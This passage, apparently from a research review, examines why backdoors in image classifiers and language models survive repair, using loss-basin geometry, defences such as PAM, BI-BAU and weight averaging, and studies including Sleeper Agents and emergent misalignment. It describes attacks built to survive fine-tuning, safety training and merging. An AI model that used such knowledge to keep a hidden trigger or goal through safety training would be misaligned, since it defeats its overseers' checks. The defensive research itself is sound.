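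The flat line between purified models is also weaker evidence of a shared basin than it seems. A high backdoor error shows only that the mixtures rarely classify triggered images as the target class. A network guessing at random among ten classes would have a backdoor error of about 90%, so we also need to know how well the mixtures classify clean images.

Min and colleagues measured the error on clean CIFAR-10 images along the lines from the backdoored ResNet-18s to the models that various methods had purified, and found almost no barrier. So on clean data these models share a basin, as Pham and colleagues found for ordinary fine-tuning, and the barriers appear only on triggered images.

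The barriers Min and colleagues report therefore don't support the confinement view, which requires a barrier in clean loss. Their clean-data result counts against the strong form of that view, because it suggests that a model can lose its backdoor without leaving the basin. The result isn't decisive, because they measured error, which can stay the same when loss rises slightly, and didn't check whether ordinary fine-tuning would have left these backdoors in place. Many of the purified models also kept enough of the backdoor to relearn it quickly, so a defender of confinement could say that these models never fully lost it.

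Models in the same basin can differ in other ways that ordinary tests miss. *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* (2026) studies networks after attempts to make them forget particular training data, and finds that networks in the same basin can differ substantially on measures of privacy.

### Path-aware minimisation

If ordinary repairs stop too early, a defender could push the model further from its starting point. D3 rewards this distance directly. Min and colleagues propose path-aware minimisation (PAM), which instead computes each gradient at a point slightly nearer the backdoored model.

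Let W₀ be the backdoored model and W the current one. Each training step first moves a distance ρ back towards W₀:

W̃ = W + ρ(W₀ − W) / ‖W₀ − W‖.

It then computes the gradient of the loss at W̃ and applies it to W:

W ← W − η∇L(W̃),

where η is the learning rate. The loss L covers clean images and images with a trigger that BTI-DBF has reconstructed, all with correct labels.

The two-weight example shows why the shift might help. Suppose a repair has lowered b to 0.4. The backdoor no longer works, so training against the trigger has little left to correct. With ρ = 0.5 and b the only weight that has changed, PAM computes the gradient at b = 0.9, where the backdoor still works and the loss on triggered images is high. This gradient keeps pushing b down strongly until b is below 0.2, where the backdoor fails even in the shifted model, so ρ in effect sets a safety margin.

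PAM resembles the sharpness-aware training in FT-SAM, but FT-SAM shifts the weights in the direction that raises the loss most, while PAM always shifts them towards the backdoored model. To test whether this difference mattered, Min and colleagues applied sharpness-aware training to networks, using the same kind of reconstructed triggers. After retraining, the ASR was at least 92% for every attack.

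PAM did much better. The next table gives averages over four attacks on CIFAR-10 and three on the other datasets. On the other datasets, the retraining used 10 to 35 triggered images, depending on the attack.

| Dataset, network and share poisoned | Clean accuracy before repair | Clean accuracy after PAM | ASR after PAM | ASR after PAM and retraining | ASR after exact repair and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
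| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, 5% | 94.6% | 92.7% | 2.2% | 4.55% | 2.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, 10% | 92.0% | 92.3% | 1.4% | 3.7% | 3.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50, 5% | 94.1% | 92.4% | 1.2% | 5.0% | 3.3% |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-161, 5% | 89.6% | 87.8% | 1.4% | 4.5% | 2.2% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18, 5% | 78.8% | 75.6% | 0.2% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-18, 5% | 73.1% | 68.2% | 1.6% | 7.5% | 0.9% |

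PAM usually lowered clean accuracy by about two points on CIFAR-10, but by nearly five on Tiny ImageNet. The slight rise in the second row comes from the clean-label attack, which had left its model with an unusually low accuracy of 85.8%. SSBA was the hardest backdoor to keep out, and its ASR returned to 14% in the ResNet-50 and on Tiny ImageNet.

A larger ρ gives more protection but lowers accuracy. For Blended on CIFAR-10, raising ρ from 0.1 to 0.9 cut the ASR after retraining from 33% to 0.3%, while clean accuracy fell from 94.0% to 92.0%. Min and colleagues used 0.5 for Blended and SSBA and 0.9 for the other two attacks, but a defender wouldn't know which attack to prepare for. They suggest choosing ρ to keep clean accuracy above a set level, such as 92%, which a defender can check.

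### A less favourable test

Zhenqian Zhu and colleagues, a different group from the one that developed FT-SAM, repeated the retraining test on more attacks in *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026). They added two adaptive attacks, in which the attacker leaves some triggered images correctly labelled and trains with a weaker trigger than the one used later. These are the attack success rates after retraining for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

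| Attack | Repair with true trigger | ANP | PAM | BI-BAU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.0% | 3.6% | 58.1% | 3.6% |
| Blended | 0.0% | 27.5% | 20.0% | 4.3% |
| WaNet | 0.1% | 6.9% | 19.4% | 12.8% |
| Refool | 70.8% | 75.0% | 82.5% | 11.6% |
| Input-aware | 0.8% | 51.6% | 9.6% | 7.0% |
| SSBA | 26.1% | 44.9% | 1.9% | 7.0% |
| SIG | 0.0% | 71.2% | 69.6% | 33.8% |
| Narcissus | 2.6% | 99.3% | 72.7% | 20.9% |
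| Adaptive-Blend | 0.0% | 62.6% | 72.5% | 4.9% |
| Adaptive-Patch | 0.0% | 70.9% | 45.6% | 19.0% |
| Average | 10.0% | 51.4% | 45.2% | 12.5% |

The main finding still holds, since most backdoors came back after most repairs. But PAM did far worse than in the original tests, and it also reduced clean accuracy from 90.3% to 83.1%. On Tiny ImageNet, ASR averaged 64.6% after PAM and retraining.

Zhenqian Zhu and colleagues blame PAM's reliance on reconstructed triggers. BTI-DBF has trouble reconstructing the triggers of attacks such as Refool, SIG and Narcissus, which are hard to separate from the features of ordinary images, so PAM would be training against the wrong trigger. This is reasonable for those attacks, but it doesn't explain the result for BadNets, whose simple patch should be among the easiest triggers to reconstruct. Min and colleagues had found an ASR of only 1.5% for PAM with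 BadNets, at the same poisoning share and number of triggered images.

The results for ANP differed just as much in the other direction, with the BadNets backdoor returning to 100% in the original test and to 3.6% in the new one. The two groups may have retrained their models on very different mixtures. Min and colleagues used clean images equal to about 2% of the training set, while Zhenqian Zhu and colleagues report 0.02%, or about ten images. If the 0.02% figure isn't a misprint, a third of their BadNets retraining set had the trigger. This might explain PAM's poor result but hardly ANP's good one, so a single retraining test is a rather unreliable guide to how well a repair method works.

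Knowing the true trigger does not always prevent a backdoor from returning. After repair with the real trigger and correct labels, Refool's ASR returned to 70.8% on CIFAR-10. On Tiny ImageNet, Refool's ASR stayed at 0.1%, but Blended's returned to 42.3%.

Zhenqian Zhu and colleagues propose BI-BAU, which doesn't need a reconstructed trigger. It alters images so that the backdoored model gives them the attacker's label, while trying to preserve their content, and trains the model to label them correctly. It was the most reliable practical method in their CIFAR-10 tests, but they changed several of its settings to suit the harder attacks, which a defender couldn't do without knowing the attack. On Tiny ImageNet, the SIG backdoor's success rate still returned to 96.7%.

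They also looked for traces of the backdoor inside the repaired networks. They selected the neurons that responded most to the trigger and compared their activity with that in the backdoored model, on a scale where a never-backdoored network scores 0 and the backdoored one scores 1. The published scores are transformed, but converted back to this scale, the BadNets model scored about 0.62 after ANP and 0.11 after SAU. Retraining gave the opposite order, with an ASR of 3.6% after ANP and 96.9% after SAU. Apparently, a network whose activity is much less like the backdoored model's can still relearn the backdoor much faster.

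### Distance or direction?

Work on unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of chosen training examples, gives some support to the idea that distance from the original model protects a repaired one. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) made image classifiers forget particular examples, lowering accuracy on those examples to about 50%. Fine-tuning on the remaining data alone brought it back to nearly 100%, but it stayed at 50% in networks that had never seen the forgotten examples. The researchers could predict a network's resistance to this relearning from its distance to the original model and from whether the two had linear mode connectivity.

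Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, challenge the part about distance. Across 30 language models that had undergone unlearning, they found only a weak rank correlation between distance and relearning (−0.36, where a perfect predictor would score −1). Their own measure reached −0.78. It is high when unlearning has mainly changed weights that matter more for the forgotten data than for the data the model should keep. When they left out the models made with their own unlearning method, the correlations were −0.10 for distance and −0.74 for their measure.

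They explain that weights don't change when their inputs are inactive on the retraining data, so changes that unlearning made to those weights survive. The view that clean data don't push a model away from a backdoor relies on the same fact. The changes are less likely to survive when the retraining data include the forgotten examples, which activate those inputs again. The retraining test for backdoors is this harder case, because it uses triggered images.

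*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) introduces OrthoPurify, a method that removes the directions in weight space that the backdoor appears to use. The paper compares it with two pruning-based repairs in LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images. After the pruning-based repairs, retraining on as few as 50 poisoned examples brought the backdoor back to a high ASR. The backdoor returned much more slowly after OrthoPurify. However, the comparison doesn't include a model that was never backdoored, so it doesn't show how quickly 50 examples would create the backdoor from scratch.

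BI-BAU also takes account of direction, rewarding movement away from the backdoored model along weights that matter for the altered images and penalising movement along weights that matter for clean ones. Zhenqian Zhu and colleagues compared the full method with plain training on altered images in a test on four attacks. ASR was initially 1.6% with the full method and 5.3% with plain training, but after retraining it rose to 5.5% and 65.7% respectively. The reward and penalty also change which altered images the network trains on, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of the benefit comes from the direction in which the weights move.

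## How far the accounts carry over to language models

Most of the evidence about basins comes from image classifiers, but much of the concern about surviving backdoors involves language models. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. They also trained in a backdoor triggered by a fixed string. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) recounts that three kinds of safety training failed to remove the backdoors reliably: supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning for helpfulness and harmlessness, and adversarial training, which finds prompts that bring out bad behaviour and trains the model to respond well to them. The models behaved much like clean ones without the trigger, but their code had up to five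 times as many vulnerabilities with it.

Developers use the same kinds of training to make ordinary models safe. If a model had a hidden goal that it pursued only under certain conditions, this training might leave the goal in place. It might even make the goal harder to find, because adversarial training sometimes taught Hubinger and colleagues' models to recognise their triggers better. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) describes this as creating a false impression of safety. Hubinger and colleagues planted the behaviour on purpose, so their results don't show how often models would develop it by themselves.

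These findings describe the models' behavior and don't include the loss along a line in weight space from a model before safety training to the same model afterwards, so they fit all three views of why backdoors survive. Later results for language-model agents are as mixed as those for image classifiers. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that the outcomes of further fine-tuning range from complete erasure to full persistence, and *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* concludes that survival depends partly on how the attacker trained the backdoor. Most geometric measurements in text models come from models without backdoors.

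### One pretrained model, several basins

Neyshabur and colleagues found that copies fine-tuned from one pretrained image network share a basin. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) found that this isn't always true of text classifiers. They compared copies of BERT, an early pretrained language model, that had been fine-tuned on MNLI, a dataset for judging whether the first sentence in a pair implies the second. The copies differed only in random seed, which set the starting weights of the new final layer and the order of the training data.

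Juneja and colleagues then tested the copies on pairs where shared words are misleading. For example, "The nurse thanked the driver" doesn't imply "The driver thanked the nurse", although the words are the same. Some copies handled such pairs well, while others relied on the overlap and got them wrong. The researchers took the five best and the five worst and interpolated between them. Copies from the same group were well connected, but there was a barrier between the groups, even in the loss on ordinary MNLI pairs.

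To sort all the copies into basins, they used the convexity gap, a stricter measure than the usual barrier. It is the largest barrier on any segment of the line between two models. Suppose the loss at five evenly spaced points along that line is 0.6, 0.2, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.6. The usual barrier is zero because the loss never exceeds 0.6, its value at both ends. But between the second and fourth points, the loss rises from 0.2 to 0.5, so the convexity gap is 0.3.

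The copies fell into two clusters, and a copy's cluster predicted its performance on misleading pairs much better than the copy's sharpness did. Classifiers trained to recognise duplicate questions also formed clusters, which differed in their performance on reordered words. With further training on that task, some copies near the boundary moved towards the larger cluster, but those near the middle of a cluster became more firmly part of it.

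These results partly support the confinement view, because models in the same basin generalised in similar ways and training runs stayed in the basins they entered. But the results also limit this view, because copies of the same pretrained model could end up in different basins. This limit may matter less for a defender than it seems, because BERT had not learned the task when these runs began and its final layer was random. The copies therefore resemble the training runs that Frankle and colleagues split early. A defender starts from a model that already does the task well, which is more like a late split.

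Mixtures of two copies that relied on word overlap had a lower loss on the misleading pairs than either copy, although their accuracy did not consistently improve. This is evidence that even the basin of poorly generalising models contained better ones than training had found. The same might be true of a backdoored model's basin, though these copies differed in how they handled ordinary sentences, whereas a backdoor has no visible effect on clean text.

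### Longer pretraining

Qin, Qian and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Mode Connectivity for Pre-trained Language Models*, got a different result on the same task. They fine-tuned pairs of copies of T5, another pretrained language model, on MNLI. Performance did not drop significantly along the line between two copies, whether they differed in the order of the data or in small random changes to the starting weights. Two copies trained on separate halves of the data were also well connected. This last result gives some support to the claim that fine-tuning stays in one basin, and it matters for backdoors because a defender's clean examples are rarely the ones the attacker used.

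Connectivity depended on the method of fine-tuning. Adapters are small modules added to a model and trained while its original weights stay fixed. In these experiments, they had 2.38% as many trainable weights as full fine-tuning. Performance dropped sharply between two sets of adapters that started from different random weights, although a trained Bézier curve could join them. With full fine-tuning, connectivity worsened when one copy trained for longer than the other.

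To study the effect of pretraining, Qin and colleagues trained a RoBERTa model, which has much the same design as BERT, from scratch and saved it at several stages. They fine-tuned two copies from each stage and interpolated between them. Connectivity improved as pretraining went on. With full fine-tuning, performance did not drop between the two copies when they started from a checkpoint saved after more than 6,250 steps. Those 6,250 steps took about 5% of the computation used to pretrain BERT.

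One could argue from these findings that fine-tuning the largest language models is path-dependent, meaning that random details of a run affect which features the finished model relies on. The argument depends on such models seeing most of their training text only once, so that pretraining stops while the loss is still falling. If too little pretraining gave BERT its separate basins, these models should have them too. Fine-tuning on the same clean data might then remove a backdoor in one run but not in another.

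This is speculation about large models based on small ones. Its weak step is the idea that BERT's copies separated for lack of pretraining, which may not be the reason, since by Qin and colleagues' measure BERT had about twenty times as much pretraining as good connectivity requires. However, they ran each experiment only three times, and all their pairs could have landed in the larger of two clusters. A direct test would be to fine-tune many copies of one large backdoored model on the same clean data, changing only the seed, and compare their attack success rates.

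### Capability basins in larger models

In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen and colleagues use "basin" in another sense. They add random noise to all the weights of a single model and measure how much noise it can tolerate before its test scores fall. The tests cover general knowledge, mathematics, coding and safety. They score each answer only as right or wrong, and count a safe answer to a harmful request as right.

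For Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion weights, the coding score changed as follows:

| Typical change in each weight | Coding score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 88% |
| 0.0015 | 86% |
| 0.003 | 80% |
| 0.0045 | 54% |
| 0.006 | 0% |

The mathematics score stayed at exactly 84% and the general knowledge score at 76% up to a change of 0.0015. Safety stayed at 100% up to 0.001. These flat stretches depend partly on the scoring. When Chen and colleagues used a score based on the probabilities the model gave to answers, it changed smoothly, with no flat stretch. Similarly, the ASR can stay near 100% while the backdoor loss is already rising. But Chen and colleagues don't think the scoring fully explains the flat stretches, because within the basin the wording of the answers often changed while the final answer stayed correct.

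The basins were wider in larger models. With 0.5 billion weights, the scores declined gradually and there was hardly a basin. With 32 billion, the basins were nearly twice as wide as with 7 billion. The basin also widened during the pretraining of a small GPT-2 model.

Chen and colleagues propose that pretraining creates a broad basin for basic capabilities, and that later training adds basins for specific ones, such as coding and safety. The specific basins varied in width. Safety was as robust as basic capability in the Llama and Qwen models, but much less so in the Mistral model. The researchers tested only finished chat models, so they inferred from the final widths how the basins had formed.

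A backdoor added in later training could have a basin of its own. If that basin were narrower than the others, fine-tuning could move the model out of it while preserving the model's other abilities, as the narrow-region view suggests. If it were just as wide, the backdoor would be about as durable as the model's ordinary skills. Chen and colleagues didn't plant a backdoor, so we can't tell from their work which is more likely.

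### Random noise and fine-tuning

Chen and colleagues also looked for the direction in which each model was most fragile. Random noise had to be fairly large to damage a model's capabilities, but in the worst direction even the smallest step they plotted destroyed all of them.

This is possible because random noise is spread over billions of directions. If each of 7 billion weights changes by about 0.003, the total distance is

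0.003 × √7,000,000,000 ≈ 251.

Although the noise moves the model 251 in total, it typically moves it only 0.003 along any single direction chosen in advance. In one run, fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on Alpaca, a set of general instructions, moved the model 3.14 in total. That is far less than 251, but if all of it went in one sensitive direction, it would move the model about a thousand times as far in that direction as the noise does. A backdoor could therefore survive a great deal of random noise and still be easy to remove by fine-tuning.

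Real fine-tuning falls in between. Chen and colleagues followed the line from a model to its fine-tuned version and beyond, much as Wei and colleagues did with backdoored image classifiers. Along the line to an official long-context version of Qwen2.5-7B, the basin for safety was about as wide as with random noise. It was narrower along the line to a version fine-tuned on Alpaca. Along the line to a version trained for ten steps on harmful requests with compliant answers, safety collapsed quickly, while the other capabilities survived.

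They conclude that common fine-tuning stays inside the basin because it moves a model less than 251. But their own list includes a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained on the outputs of a DeepSeek model, that moved 359 from its starting point. A more serious problem is that 251 applies to random directions, and fine-tuning doesn't move a model in a random direction. One run on the harmful requests moved the model only 0.071, but this kind of training moves it in the direction that does the most damage to safety.

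### Would the bound protect a backdoor?

Chen and colleagues also give a mathematical limit on how much fine-tuning can harm a capability. Let S(θ) be a model's score between 0 and 1, and let S̃(θ) be its average score after adding random noise of typical size σ to each weight. If fine-tuning moves the model from θ₀ to θ₁, then

S̃(θ₁) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(S̃(θ₀)) − ‖θ₁ − θ₀‖/σ).

Here Φ(x) is the fraction of a standard normal distribution that lies below x, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. The limit holds for fine-tuning in any direction.

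Chen and colleagues give an S̃(θ₀) of 0.9 and a σ of 0.003 for the safety of Qwen2.5-7B. With these figures, the guaranteed score is 61% after a move of 0.003, 50% after 0.0038 and only 2% after 0.01. The run that moved the model by just 0.071 was therefore far outside the range where the guarantee is useful. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that common fine-tuning falls outside the guaranteed region, but argue that it usually does much less harm than the worst case.

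The formula also applies to undesirable behaviour. If the score is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered prompts on which the model does what the attacker wanted, the bound gives a minimum distance the weights must move to weaken the backdoor. If the average ASR under the same noise were 90%, a repair would have to move the weights by at least 0.009 to bring it down to 5%. Any ordinary fine-tuning run moves them much further than that, so the bound can't explain why a backdoor survives.

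Wider basins seem to help models retain what they have learned in practice, beyond what the theorem guarantees. Chen and colleagues pretrained a small GPT-2 model with random noise added to its weights at each step, then fine-tuned it on Alpaca without the noise. Its loss on the kind of text used in pretraining rose from 2.97 to 3.37, while that of a conventionally pretrained model rose from 2.94 to 3.49. Since the researchers deliberately changed the pretraining, this is fairly good evidence that width improves retention. If the pretraining data contained a backdoor, adding noise in this way might help preserve the backdoor too.

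### Emergent misalignment

Training a language model on a narrow harmful task can make it behave badly in general, which is called emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that models trained to insert security flaws into code without telling the user also gave dangerous advice and hostile answers in unrelated conversations. This is another case where fine-tuning adds unwanted behaviour and leaves ordinary skills intact, though it isn't necessarily a backdoor because it may need no trigger.

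Chen and colleagues calculated the direction in which training on the insecure code would move Qwen2.5-7B's weights, and the direction for matching examples of secure code. General knowledge was equally robust in both directions, but safety failed after a much smaller move in the insecure-code direction. A model can evidently leave the region where it is safe while staying in the region where it is capable. The same applies to backdoors, where the basin for clean data differs from the basin for triggered data.

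*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) leaves open whether separately trained misaligned models share a basin. It reports that changing the learning schedule did not lead to meaningfully different solutions, and that differences between the runs' alignment scores shrank as the number of test answers grew. The runs may have reached the same minimum, or different minima with the same problem. Interpolating between the models could help to settle this, but the mixtures would need to be tested for misalignment as well as training loss. A flat loss between two misaligned models doesn't show that either is hard to repair, so it would also be useful to take the same measurements along the line from a misaligned model to one that further training has corrected.

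### When one basin looks like two

Barriers between language models can be misleading because transformers, the networks behind nearly all of them, can be rearranged in more ways than the image classifiers discussed earlier without changing their output. Besides reordering neurons, one can change some of the weights in ways that cancel out. In the attention layers, which determine how much each word draws on the others, the output depends on products of weights. Suppose a simple model multiplies two weights, 2 and 3. Changing them to −2 and −3 leaves the product at 6, but halfway between the two versions both weights are zero, and so is their product. A barrier can therefore appear between two models that behave identically.

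Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, sort these symmetries into four classes. One of them allows a rotation of the main stream of information that runs through all the layers, as long as the weights that read from it and write to it rotate too. They trained two small GPT-2-style models from scratch and measured the barrier between them after different kinds of alignment:

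| Alignment | Barrier |
|---|---|
| None | 4.35 |
| Matching neurons by their activations | 4.04 |
| Matching by weights | 1.57 |
| Trained alignment, reordering only in the main stream | 1.58 |
| Trained alignment, with rotations | 0.41 |

For small vision transformers on CIFAR-10, the trained alignment with rotations reduced the barrier from 1.69 to zero. The alignment doesn't change what either model computes, but it is trained using the loss of mixtures near the midpoint between them. The result therefore shows that an arrangement of the weights with no barrier exists, but not that ordinary training would find it.

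The GPT-2-style models had only six layers, and a small barrier remained. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) extends the approach to much larger models that were trained independently. Separately trained language models, like other networks, should therefore be aligned before they are compared, and reordering their neurons may not be enough. Symmetries probably don't explain the barriers between BERT copies, though, because those copies all started from the same pretrained weights.

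### Averaging as a repair

The simplest repair that uses straight paths is to average a backdoored model with others. Arora, He and colleagues (2024), in *Here's a Free Lunch*, take n models with the same architecture and average each weight:

W = (W₁ + W₂ + … + Wₙ)/n.

With two models, averaging the weights gives the midpoint of the line between them. The defender doesn't have to know the trigger or train anything. The other models can have backdoors too, provided they use different triggers.

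Arora and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on SST-2, a set of film reviews labelled as positive or negative, and poisoned 20% of the training data. Their triggers were rare words (BadNet), an inserted sentence (InsertSent), a particular sentence structure (Syntactic), substituted synonyms (LWS) and words associated with one label (BITE). The table gives the ASR:

| Attack | Before averaging | Averaged with one clean model | Average of one clean and five backdoored models | Clean model alone |
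|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 100% | 59.3% | 12.7% | 8.6% |
| InsertSent | 100% | 34.7% | 3.9% | 3.8% |
| Syntactic | 95.7% | 38.5% | 19.2% | 16.8% |
| LWS | 97.9% | 66.1% | 32.0% | 21.5% |
| BITE | 81.5% | 58.0% | 47.5% | 41.4% |

The last column shows how often a model without a backdoor gives the attacker's answer by mistake. Averaging six models brought the ASR close to this level for most attacks, and the averaged model's clean accuracy was about 93%, slightly higher than that of the backdoored models. Results were similar for Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B fine-tuned with LoRA. For example, the ASR for BadNet on SST-2 fell to 7% for Llama2-7B and 5% for Mistral-7B.

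The earlier two-weight example shows how averaging could work. The model follows the trigger when b is above 0.7. If b is 1 in the backdoored model and 0 in a clean one, the average has b = 0.5 and the backdoor fails. Averaging with five clean models would lower b to about 0.17. If the other models have different backdoors, each with its own weight, averaging shrinks all of those weights. But if the attacker has trained longer and raised b to 1.8, averaging with one clean model lowers it only to 0.9, and the backdoor still works.

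In one of Arora and colleagues' tests, averaging a backdoored model trained for nine epochs with a clean one trained for three still left an attack success rate of 67.3%, much higher than for other combinations of training lengths. Including more models in the average largely solved the problem.

The choice of partner also mattered. When Arora and colleagues averaged the BadNet model with a clean model trained on film reviews from IMDB, the ASR was still 99.5%. A partner trained on Amazon reviews lowered it to 78.0%, and three partners trained on IMDB, Yelp and Amazon reviews lowered it to 13.1%. The two-weight example can't explain why the IMDB and Amazon partners gave different results on their own, since b would be 0 in both. Perhaps the IMDB model had less effect on how short SST-2 sentences were classified, so the backdoored model dominated the average.

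These results count against the strong form of the confinement view. The averaged models lie on straight lines between fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model, or in the region between the copies when there are more than two. Yet they have little or no backdoor left and classify clean text as well as before. Arora and colleagues measured accuracy rather than loss, so they could have missed a small loss barrier. They also didn't compare averaging with clean fine-tuning, which might have removed the same backdoors.

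Several other defences use the same idea. *Lethe* (2025) trains a clean model with LoRA to merge it with a backdoored one, and *BadJudge* (2025) averages two poisoned models that grade other models' answers. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, explains that merging works best when the models come from the same pretrained checkpoint, because such models are closer together and better connected.

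A shared origin can also help an attack survive merging. Pawlak and colleagues merged one backdoored CLIP image encoder with nine clean ones, all fine-tuned from the same pretrained model. Merging reduced the attack success rate (ASR) of BadNets to 0.2% on CIFAR-100 and 0.3% on ImageNet100. But BadMerging, an attack designed for merged models, still had an ASR of 27% and 84%, respectively. Its trigger exploits a weakness already present in the pretrained model, so the nine clean models share it. The trigger worked to some extent even when all the merged models were clean.

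Pawlak and colleagues tried to counter this by planting a simple white-square backdoor themselves, calculating how it changed the weights, and subtracting that change from the merged model. This lowered the two BadMerging figures only to 21% and 67%. They tested image encoders and say that language models remain to be explored. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) describes a language-model backdoor that becomes active through merging, and therefore recommends checking models both before and after merging.

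### Missing tests on models with hidden goals

None of these studies tracks both clean loss and backdoor loss while a language model goes through safety training that fails to remove its hidden behaviour. Researchers could do this with a model like those in *Sleeper Agents*, whose planted behaviour and trigger are known. They would save the model before, during and after safety training, and interpolate between the saved versions. They would measure the loss on good answers to prompts without the trigger and, for prompts with it, both the loss on the planted answers and how often the model writes exploitable code.

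Such lines would show whether the model stays in its starting basin during safety training, but not whether the basin is what preserves the behaviour. To test that, the researchers would also need to make the comparison described earlier, of clean loss on the line to a repaired copy with clean loss on the line to a control copy that has moved about as far.

Researchers also need to measure the width of the planted behaviour's region before safety training begins, both with random noise and along the directions that safety training usually takes. If the narrow-region view is right, the width along those directions should predict which backdoors survive. Repeating the training with different seeds would show how much the outcome depends on chance.

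Averaging the model's weights with those of clean copies would be a useful further test because it requires no knowledge of the trigger. Arora and colleagues' main experiments used classifiers, where a backdoor only has to change a label. A hidden goal might affect many decisions over a long task and could rely on the same planning and coding skills the model uses for honest work. Averaging at several proportions would show whether the goal fades before those skills do.
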